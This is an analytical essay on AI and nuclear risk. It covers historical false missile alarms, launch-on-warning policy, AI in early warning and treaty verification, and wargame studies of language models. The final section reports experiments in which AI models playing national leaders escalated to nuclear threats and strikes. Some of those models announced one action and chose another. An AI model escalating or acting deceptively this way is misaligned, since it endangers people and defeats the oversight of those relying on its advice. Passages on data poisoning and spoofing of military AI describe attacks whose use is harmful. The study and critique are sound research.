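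Machine learning might have helped most in this case. A classifier trained on years of cloud reflections might have recognised the glint, though a system only a year old would have had few examples of such a rare alignment. The Soviet Union apparently solved the problem by placing satellites in a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle. A slower launch rule would also have worked, because ground radars would have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming.

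On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 1,500 km. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine, the kind that might explode a warhead high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

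Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, called it "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert" in testimony quoted by the Nuclear Museum. According to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Forden himself infers that Yeltsin's screen showed no mass attack under way, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock.

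The radar crews correctly detected a large rocket climbing. Better software might have shown sooner that it was heading away from Russia, but the crews mainly needed to know whose rocket it was. The launching side had sent a notification beforehand, but Russia Matters mentions possible lapses in communication. A notice that reached the crews would probably have prevented the alarm. Waiting a few minutes would also have resolved it, but governments are reluctant to wait when they fear an attack that begins by blinding their radars.

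The United States later proposed a jointly staffed centre near Moscow for sharing early-warning data. Forden doubts its value because Russia would never trust Americans to pass on signs of a US attack. He thinks outside help is useful only if it makes Russia more confident in its own sensors.

### What near misses cannot show

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Brown told Carter that the system had worked, because people had caught the machine's errors in time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, though GAO wrote that the recent false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting the organisation was at fault. He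 argues the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension.

The peaceful end of all four alarms is too little evidence to show how likely such an alarm is to cause nuclear war. All four would have ended peacefully about 6% of the time if each had carried a 50% chance of war, and almost always if each had carried a chance of one in a million. Officers evaluated 147 possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980, but even that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 2% for each. That calculation also assumes that the alarms were independent and equally risky, but most were probably easy to dismiss, and a single hard case in a crisis could carry far more risk than a hundred routine ones.

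The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD did not log false messages caused by computer faults, though its spokesmen estimated two or three a year. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, became public only in 2012, and its details remained classified. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* later added more previously unpublished records. Far less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about those of other nuclear powers.

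The incidents show that errors keep occurring for new reasons. The test site removed the cause of the 1979 alarm but did not address the chip failure. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed known problems but that false events had not stopped. An AI system that fixes past errors may therefore do little to prevent the next one, and it may also fail in new ways.

### Launch on warning and de-alerting

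Launch on warning exists because missiles in silos can't move and an enemy knows where they are. A government that expects to lose them may want to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. In the late 1970s the United States included such an option, "launch under attack", in its nuclear war plan. Odom objected in a 1979 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this. He added that the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

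Infrared satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an intercontinental missile, almost its whole flight, while the radars in the far north gave about 15. Roughly half the flight would be over before radar could confirm the attack, and every step from assessment to launch had to fit into the time left. Gates put the president's share of that time at three to seven minutes, about as long as officers took to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. The radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning in total for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast. Newer sensors may detect more, but the flight times of ballistic missiles have not increased.

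Some defenders of the present posture, including Huessy in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, deny that American missiles are on a "hair trigger". Huessy cites the Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater, who did stress that many steps under senior civilian and military control separate an alert from an attack. A president with the option of launching on warning may also decline to use it. But the option has a deadline, and a president who might use it has to decide before then, however uncertain the evidence is.

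De-alerting proposals differ mainly in how long they would delay a launch. The mildest would remove launch on warning from war plans and train forces to ride out an attack before responding. A government could do this quickly because the missiles would not need to be altered, but a rival could not verify it. A stronger proposal would disable missiles in a way that technicians must reverse at each silo, which could take hours. The strongest would store warheads away from missiles, which could add days and would be easier for inspectors to check. When George H. W. Bush pledged in September 1991 to withdraw short-range weapons, he also lowered readiness without a treaty by taking American bombers off constant alert, along with land-based missiles due to retire under START I.

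Critics answer that de-alerted forces could make a crisis worse. Suppose one country needs 6 hours to make its missiles ready and its rival needs 24. If both begin at once, the first has 18 hours in which it can fire at missiles that can't yet fire back. The rival therefore has a reason to start early, which the first country may take as preparation for an attack. Each might then race to finish and feel pressure to fire once it had, a problem that forces kept always ready avoid.

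Supporters of de-alerting reply that winning such a race is pointless if the loser can still retaliate. A country with enough missiles on submarines at sea can lose every silo and still destroy the attacker. Governments could also agree on similar reactivation times and let inspectors watch for preparations. A race that lasts hours leaves time to use a hotline, while a false alarm under launch on warning may leave only minutes.

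The reply is convincing where both sides have forces that could survive a first strike. It is weaker for a country that has few submarines or fears its rival can find them. It also does not apply equally to every proposal, because a country that only gives up launch on warning has nothing to reactivate and so creates no race. That country instead accepts that a real attack might destroy its silo missiles before it responds. Forden estimates that each of the four false alarms lasted less than ten minutes, so even this mildest step would have given officers time to resolve all four.

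### When a better detector makes an alarm harder to doubt

A detector that rarely gives a false alarm can still be wrong most times it sounds, because real attacks are much rarer than errors. Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change a leader's mind. Let *p* be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* the chance that it sounds when there is none. Then

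P(attack | alarm) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the following example all the figures are invented, and *d* is close to 1.

| Situation | Chance of attack in the hour | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, ordinary detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Peacetime, tenfold better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
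| Crisis, ordinary detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, tenfold better detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |

The figures are not wildly unrealistic. An hourly chance of one in a million adds up to about 0.9% a year. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, or roughly one every 4,000 hours, and none concerned a real attack.

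In peacetime, leaders should doubt an alarm from either detector. In a crisis, they should probably believe it, especially if it comes from the better detector. The better detector produces a tenth as many false alarms, but if it produces one in a crisis, a leader who reasons correctly will be about 99% sure that missiles are on the way. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because they were new and had known problems. An officer whose system had been right for years would not have that reason to doubt it.

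Better detection can still lower the risk. The hourly chance of a mistaken launch is roughly *f* × *L*, where *f* is the hourly chance of a false alarm and *L* is the chance that leaders fire when one sounds. A detector that cuts *f* to a tenth lowers the risk unless *L* rises more than tenfold. If leaders would have fired on half of all false alarms before, *L* can at most double, and the risk falls to a fifth or less. If they would have fired on 5% before and would now fire on 60%, the risk rises by 20%. Giving up launch on warning reduces *L* directly, whichever detector a country has. The two measures would work well together, but only the change in launch rules protects against a false alarm that everyone believes.

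A detector's high confidence can be misleading. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes an episode from October 1979, when the Pentagon connected Odom to a threat assessment conference at four in the morning. One of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD repeated its confidence in the system while Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed.

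*Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reports that two days later investigators had found neither a malfunction nor a cause, though the software was supposed to distinguish falling space debris from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. The radar's confidence could at best show that it was tracking a real object, not that the Soviet Union had chosen to start a nuclear war by firing one missile into the sea.

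### What AI could add

American warning systems are partly automated, but people interpret the data. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes ways AI could help them. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or search satellite, radar and intelligence data together for connections that analysts would miss. It could also spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. Quicker checking would leave leaders more time to think.

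Little public information is available about actual projects. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from many sources to identify missile and space threats. These descriptions give the developers' aims but no results from tests on live warning data, and such results are likely to stay secret.

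Chris McGuire, a former official who dealt with nuclear weapons and arms control at the US State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. He would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. The distinction between warning and decision is clear in law and procedure, but less clear in practice when a president has five minutes to decide and almost all the evidence comes through the warning system.

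One difficulty is the lack of training data on nuclear attacks. A model can learn what a missile launch looks like from many examples, including tests and the Iraqi Scuds that American satellites detected in the Gulf War of 1991. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so the model can't learn from examples which launches begin one. This matters because some false alarms start with real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four from a submarine training area near the Kuril Islands, and one of them appeared for a time to be heading towards the United States. Agahi similarly argues that a system may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

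Developers could fill the gap with simulations. Hruby and Miller warn that simulated warning failures would have to be built carefully, because machine-learning systems can fail badly in situations unlike their training data. A model trained on simulated attacks could also mistake a simulation for a real attack. In the false alarm of November 1979, such a model, given only NORAD's processed data, would probably have judged the apparent attack genuine, because it was a realistic simulation. Officers rejected it because they could check the sensors separately.

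This is also a reason to be cautious about combining sensors. Two independent sensors are valuable because they rarely fail together. If software merges their data before anyone sees it, a software fault can corrupt both. Designers can avoid this by keeping the raw data on separate displays, as SAC and the Pentagon had in 1979 and 1980, but people still need time to compare the displays.

An enemy could also try to deceive the software. Hruby and Miller distinguish data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, from spoofing, in which someone designs an input to make a finished model err. Either could hide a real attack or make the software report a false one. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing military AI against poisoning and spoofing were at a very early stage. Older systems can be deceived too, but their engineers can usually trace why a simple rule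 gave a certain answer. This may be impossible with a neural network, and an officer with minutes to decide may simply trust its output. Researchers call this tendency automation bias and have tested it in experiments.

Agahi points to the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 as a warning about unchecked AI assessments. The US military used AI to help identify targets, and a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. The comparison with early warning is limited, since choosing targets in a conventional war is a different task from recognising missiles in flight. It is more relevant to how governments use the time that AI saves, since Agahi reports that AI greatly shortened the targeting process in Iran.

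Early warning has a similar precedent. American infrared satellites began operating in the 1970s and gave leaders more time than radar alone, and by the end of that decade the American war plan included an option to launch within that time. Better warning may not have caused the change, since Soviet missiles were also becoming more threatening to American silos. But this history shows that a government may use extra minutes to make a fast launch practical. If AI confirmed an attack in one minute instead of six, a government could use the time saved in the same way, particularly if a rival was also speeding up.

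All of these uses call for specialised AI. A more general system might be better at judging political context, but it would also lack real attacks to learn from, and its reasoning would be harder to test. In the four historical cases, the immediate cause could have been dealt with by ordinary remedies, such as a second sensor, an error-checking code, a separate test site or a notice that reached the right people. If a country gives up launch on warning, better detection is no longer its main protection against firing by mistake. Early warning would still help it move leaders and bombers to safety, and fewer false alarms would mean fewer sudden alerts for a rival to misread.

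## AI in checking compliance with nuclear agreements

Governments sometimes find a treaty's compliance checks harder to accept than its limits on weapons. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout and routines, which would help an attacker. AI's usefulness to arms control depends largely on whether it eases or worsens this tension between verification and secrecy.

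### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals could often save money and reduce danger by limiting an arms race. But a deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it shifts the balance of power. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off and use it to explain why arms control is so rare.

Two governments can agree to an arms control deal only if *m* ≤ *c*, where *m* is the least access that would let one detect a violation large enough to matter, and *c* is the most access the other can grant before the damage to its security outweighs what it gains from the deal. For ships and missile silos, *m* is low because they are big. *m* is high where a small secret violation would change the balance, as when a country without nuclear weapons builds one.

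Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examined how new technology would affect the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing military secrets. A sensor that works from outside a country's borders, such as one on a satellite, reduces the access an inspecting government must request. It adds no new danger, since satellites would pass overhead with or without a treaty.

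When monitoring equipment is inside a country, the host wants proof that it collects only what the treaty allows. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A fixed camera offers much of it, but a human inspector offers less, because he can look around and nobody can check what he remembers. Hosts have reason to worry, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely gathered intelligence. Technology can also make agreement harder if it helps a government hide violations, or easier if it hides only secrets that the treaty doesn't cover.

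| Effect | Small satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring from outside | Far more images, at lower cost | Faster analysis of more data, but with unpredictable failures |
| Control over what inspectors learn | Rarely an issue, since nobody enters the country | Much weaker, because the software is secret and its inferences are hard to foresee |
| Hiding violations | Harder overall, though knowing what satellites can detect helps in designing decoys | Easier, because software can be fooled |
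| Vaynman's overall judgement | Agreements more likely | Agreements less likely |

Her pessimism about AI comes mostly from the second row. A government preparing for an inspection used to have a fair idea of what to cover up. If a rival's software can combine one harmless-looking detail with thousands from other sources, the government no longer knows which details are harmless. The rival could reassure it by explaining how the software works, but that would reveal the rival's capabilities.

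The argument is theoretical, and it applies most strongly to treaties that send inspectors or equipment into a country. An agreement checked entirely by satellite would avoid much of the problem.

### Showing weapons to satellites

In a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, a few months before New START was due to expire, Igor Morić and Matt Korda proposed an agreement that satellites could verify without inspectors. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data. Earlier treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Under Morić and Korda's method, which they call "cooperative technical means", each side would also open, uncover or mark its weapons so that satellites could count them. They offer this as a fallback until a fuller treaty becomes possible. The arrangement could be informal, so that it wouldn't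 need ratification.

The inspecting government would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo's door while a satellite passed overhead. The host would open the missile hatches of submarines in port in the same way. To let the inspecting government count warheads, the host would remove the nose cover of a chosen missile and leave its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, exposed. Bombers and mobile launchers would have codes painted on them large enough to read from space. Crews could hide or remove a launcher's markings when it left on patrol so that a rival could not use them to track it.

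Image recognition would have two main uses. At air bases, software would count the nuclear bombers among other aircraft in images from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. In clear weather, the system would also direct a sharper optical camera at the codes on the aircraft. At warhead stores, software would compare radar images from successive passes. Vehicles disturb the ground slightly, which changes the returning signal, so the software could alert an analyst to unusual traffic. The host country could make this traffic easier to detect by surfacing the access roads with compacted sand or by laying metal chains across them that a truck would shift.

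| Task | How New START inspectors did it | Remote substitute | Role of AI | What satellites could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a launcher holds a missile | Examined launchers they chose at a base | Host opens the door or hatch | Little | Whether the object inside is a decoy |
| Count warheads on a missile | Counted covered re-entry vehicles | Host exposes them to a satellite | Little | Whether each one contains a nuclear warhead |
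| Identify bombers and mobile launchers | Read identification tags | Cameras read painted codes | Finds and counts bombers | Where launchers on patrol are |
| Monitor warheads in storage | Could not enter the stores | Radar tracks changes on the roads | Flags unusual traffic | The movement of a few warheads |

Parts of the plan depend on better images than companies now sell. The sharpest commercial images show about 30 centimetres per pixel. In one such image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or seals that keep water out. Government satellites take sharper images. One that Trump posted in 2019, of an Iranian launch site, had a resolution of about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think satellites of this quality could probably show whether a silo was loaded, given good weather and some help from the host country, such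 as painting the missile tip a bright colour. They did not test this on a silo.

Timing is less of a problem. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and support vehicles. A government that receives images more than once every 12 hours has a good chance of catching the operation, and simulations suggest that commercial satellites already pass often enough.

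Remote checks would also disturb a base less than a visit, so a treaty could allow more of them. In an invented example, a country has 400 silos and has secretly loaded 20 that it declared empty. Ten random checks would find at least one of them about 40% of the time, and fifty checks about 94% of the time. This assumes the satellite can tell a loaded silo from an empty one, and more checks don't help much if a decoy fools it every time.

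New START inspections had gaps too, so the comparison with inspectors is closer than it may seem. Inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile per visit. After they announced which base they would inspect, the host had an hour before it had to stop all movement there, and Russia often used that hour to drive mobile launchers out. Morić and Korda also note that in January 2025, years after the last inspection, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

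AI plays a fairly small part in checking compliance with nuclear agreements. New START allowed each side at most 800 launchers and bombers, most of them at known bases, and human analysts can count that many. Over about two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts using satellite imagery reported hundreds of new Chinese missile silos. Most of the new transparency would come from satellites and the inspected country's cooperation. Software matters more at storage sites, where people would otherwise have to compare radar images of every road after every satellite pass.

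### Images, earthquakes and camera footage

Morić and Korda illustrate automated counting with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software marked and classified the aircraft and helicopters. They give no error rate, so the example shows that the method can work, but not how often it would confuse a bomber with a transport plane or miss one.

As in early warning, even accurate software gives mostly false alerts when its target is rare enough. If 100 of a million image tiles contained a mobile launcher, software that found 95% of the launchers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other tiles would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The software would still help analysts, who would have roughly 1,100 tiles to examine instead of a million. But more than nine in ten alerts would be false, so an alert alone would be too weak a basis for an accusation.

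If a treaty required all 100 launchers to stay at declared bases covering 1,000 tiles, the same software would produce 95 correct alerts there and about one false alert. The treaty would improve the software's results more than most engineering work on the software could, though finding launchers hidden outside the bases would still require the wider search.

The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) describes a similar division of labour, in which software flags changes at a nuclear site and an analyst examines them. It also describes sensors that could find secret factories by sampling air or water across a region. Machine learning could help detect weak signals in noisy measurements, but some factories give off very little to measure. Plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges are the hardest to detect, while those that separate plutonium from spent fuel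 are comparatively easy.

Better background data would help analysts tell whether a reading is unusual. Plutonium separation releases krypton-85 gas, and commercial plants could report their emissions daily or hourly. Their operators have been reluctant to do so, and software can't make up for measurements they don't share.

Two international organisations already use machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that one of them, the body preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, uses it to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions. The body's worldwide network records tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

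Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes suits machine learning better than recognising a nuclear attack does. Earthquakes happen every day, and governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so developers have real examples of both. But the records contain far fewer small explosions that someone tried to muffle, which are the kind a cheating government would choose.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, seals, cameras and operating records to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Allison and Herzog report that the agency is applying machine learning to remote monitoring, and that automated analysis of images and video can flag anomalies for inspectors. According to Morić and Korda, the agency also uses repeated radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between observations.

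Routine use is better evidence of a tool's value than a laboratory demonstration, but it does not show how often the tool fails. When software reviews camera footage, a false alert wastes a few minutes of an inspector's time, while a missed removal of plutonium could defeat the purpose of the whole system. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore set its software to flag too many scenes rather than too few, as long as people review them. The software mostly saves labour, and it relies on cameras that are in place because governments agreed to admit them.

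Allison and Herzog warn that promising software may take years to reach inspectors while officials deal with objections about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing.

### Confirming that a warhead is real

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers more closely than warheads, partly because inspecting a warhead could reveal its design. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that each item presented for dismantlement was a genuine warhead.

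To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors could measure a property that every warhead must have, such as a certain amount of enriched uranium or plutonium. Or they could compare the object with a "golden copy", a warhead they already trust because, for instance, they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Either measurement would reveal secrets, so designers have proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and displays only "yes" or "no", though both sides then have to trust the device.

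Some researchers use a zero-knowledge protocol, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) explains it with a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a door that opens with a password. A woman who claims to know the password enters from either side, out of the checker's sight. The checker then calls out which side she must come out of. Without the password, she has a one-in-two chance of being able to do this each time, so her chance of succeeding in all of 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. If she does succeed in all of them, the checker can be almost certain that she knows the password without learning what it is.

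Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy used a neural network in place of the golden copy, a reference warhead, because the copy could itself be fake or leak secrets. In their design, a neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium-235, and the neutrons from that fission pass through a plastic plate 10 centimetres thick. The plate has 400 holes, and the host fills 60% of them in a secret pattern. The plate scatters the neutrons so that the readings on a grid of 1,024 detectors no longer show the warhead's shape. The network uses these readings to classify the warhead as genuine or fake.

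The team tested the idea only in computer simulations. One simulated warhead had a core of 12 kilograms of uranium, about 96% of it uranium-235. To make fakes, they lowered that share to 49% or removed 4 kilograms of the uranium. They report that the network could tell real warheads from fakes, but they published no accuracy figure and kept the other warhead designs secret. The press overstated the project's progress. The Star ran the headline *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), though the text below it said the project had cleared only its first step.

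The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium as a genuine warhead if they had the right mass and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the network ignores the warhead's design and so can't reveal it. But a government could cheat by handing over loose uranium and keeping the warhead. It would lose valuable material, though a country with a large stockpile could spare it. The method also can't confirm a warhead with a plutonium core, because it detects uranium-235.

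Both sides would also have difficulty trusting the software. Lyu and colleagues propose that they jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal it. Even so, the inspectors would want to be sure that the host had not trained the network to accept one particular fake, and the host would want to be sure that the computer was not storing the readings.

An American team has instead removed computers altogether. Chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to show, so nobody can prove that a chip has no hidden function. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit the team built from about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows and shows the total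 on a row of lights. The raw signal, which could contain secrets, passes through just 15 of the parts.

In the laboratory, the team used plates of highly enriched uranium in place of a real warhead and plates of depleted uranium in place of a fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed with one another, and the depleted plates gave a different result. The team did not test an actual warhead, and left open how to make sure nobody had swapped a part before delivery and how to check the detector and cables. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) also reports a successful demonstration, in which a neutron camera behind a patterned mask confirmed a true match and rejected a false one.

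For warheads, methods without AI are ahead of the neural network. Researchers have tried them on physical objects, and the two governments could check a simple circuit more easily than a trained network.

### Hiding from AI monitoring

Spoofing is as much a danger for treaty monitoring as for early warning. Vaynman describes experiments in which a few stickers on a street sign made an image classifier mistake it for a different sign. A researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency, suggested that a similar trick could make a tank look like a delivery truck. Treaty monitoring is particularly vulnerable because some of the software's training examples may come from the country under inspection. A cheating government could put a conspicuous feature on its declared launchers and leave it off its secret ones so that the software would overlook them.

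Governments can also fake satellite images. Analysts can usually expose a fake by comparing it with images from other satellites, but this takes time, and a few days of confusion may be enough to hide a missile test or a short deployment. Large deceptions are harder to sustain. A secret store of warheads needs bunkers, guards and several layers of fencing, and Morić and Korda note that analysts have found new storage sites by identifying such features.

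Allison and Herzog treat the contest as a race between concealment and detection, mainly for countries that might build their first nuclear weapon. They define an index as

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *P* is a government's ability to build a weapon unnoticed and *D* is the world's ability to notice. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 to begin with, so the index starts at −30 and detection is ahead. In the model, *P* climbs smoothly because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and some of that skill carries over to weapons work. *D* rises in jumps, because governments tend to strengthen inspections only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If *P* doubled every two years, for example, and *D* did not move, concealment would overtake detection in under three years.

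The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rates, and Allison and Herzog stress that the model is an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Better AI doesn't remove the need for uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce without large buildings or detectable emissions. The asymmetry they describe still matters to the case for advanced AI, because most of the detection tools are specialised, while much of the new help for concealment would come from general-purpose models. Progress in general-purpose AI could therefore make agreements harder to verify even as specialised tools improve.

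### Can monitoring replace an agreement?

The discovery of China's missile silos suggests that governments would still need treaties even if software could find every missile. Private analysts published the silos' locations in 2021, but no agreement barred China from building them, so there was no violation to report, and its arsenal has kept growing. Knowing how many weapons a rival really has can still reassure a government that would otherwise assume the worst, but it can also cause alarm, as the discovery of the silos did in Washington.

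Software works best on familiar objects in plain view. Missile silos have looked much alike in every country for decades, so developers have plenty of labelled examples. They have few or none of a new type of weapon or a disguised depot. Whether weapons stay in view also depends on the host government, which can put a roof over its launchers if it has not promised to leave them visible. The treaties of 1972 introduced the rule against such concealment, and cooperative technical means would require considerably more of governments.

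An accusation of a treaty violation has to persuade people outside the government that makes it. The United States was sure that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, but Russia denied it for years. A score from a neural network would be even easier to dismiss. Commercial satellite images are more useful in a dispute because a government can publish them without exposing its own satellites, and anyone can examine them. Morić and Korda also propose a joint commission, like the one under New START, to settle ambiguous cases. The right to inspect a suspicious site depends on a binding agreement. The test-ban treaty's network can record a suspicious tremor, but the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has the right under it to send inspectors.

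Satellite monitoring can make an agreement possible when requiring inspections would rule it out. Russia has refused to admit American inspectors since 2022, so without satellites there may be no checking at all. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent with SALT II, which they observed for years without routine inspections. Satellites are far better now, and Russia and the United States would give up few secrets because each already knows where most of the other's launchers are.

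Using AI to improve verification helps only if distrust of verification is what prevents a deal. Such distrust was not the main obstacle to prolonging New START's limits in 2026. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is more severe for China, which has a smaller arsenal and protects it partly through secrecy. China may want a rival to remain unsure which of its silos hold missiles. Opening the silos for American satellites to photograph would remove that doubt, and the same images could help in planning an attack.

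None of the uses described here requires more than specialised AI. General-purpose models might be better at combining different kinds of sources, such as shipping records, company filings and technical papers in many languages, to find signs of a secret purchase. Intelligence agencies already trace such purchases with pattern-recognition software, and a more capable system might find links that this software misses. But one government would be doing this analysis privately, and Vaynman expects this kind of inference to make other governments more afraid of inspections. Greater capability is a drawback in equipment that rivals must all trust, because each side has more to check.

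## Experiments with AI advice in nuclear crises

Verification and early warning mostly require specialised software. A general-purpose system might be better than any narrow tool for advising a leader in a crisis, because the questions span intelligence, diplomacy, law and military options. Researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated nuclear crises, and have separately tested how people respond to advice from software.

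### Models in the role of leader

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which five AI models made decisions for rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. They took peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally chose serious violence or a nuclear strike. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a US-China wargame could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

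A later experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), produced the best-known figure in this debate, that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

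In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a value between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the values to the models. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a large enough lead won the game. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model intended.

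| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or more, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more, a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000, all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne uses the figure of 95% for two different things. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning an action valued at 450 or more. Both figures correspond to 20 of the 21 games.

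The count of nuclear use is also ambiguous, because the scale places two threats, at 850 and 950, above actual nuclear strikes at 450, 575 and 725. A game in which a player threatened the rival's cities but fired nothing could therefore count as nuclear use, and Payne records three such threats made before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. The accident rule could also turn a threat into a strike that the model had not chosen. It certainly inflated the figures for all-out war, which GPT-5.2 reached twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

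The rules encouraged escalation. A player gained ground by acting more forcefully than its rival, and no player scored for ending the crisis peacefully. Players in one scenario read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or that the human taboo on nuclear use has never faced such pressure. The scoring is a simpler explanation for much of the result.

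It can't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In one game GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was steadily losing territory. GPT-5.2 also changed most when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, and its median highest action rose from 175 to 900. This would be worrying in an adviser for crises that leave only minutes to decide. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, such as the survival of the regime, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines.

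Supporters expect predicting a rival's moves to be one of the main benefits of AI advice, but the results are mixed. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed the rival's action by 85 points on average. That is less than most single steps near the top of the scale, but lower down it is about the distance from a diplomatic protest, at 3, to strikes deep inside the rival's territory, at 90. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, just before GPT-5.2's final move became an all-out attack. In one of them, Gemini's forecast was seriously wrong, because it had predicted a conventional offensive and GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. In the other, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 did choose a threat before the accident rule escalated it.

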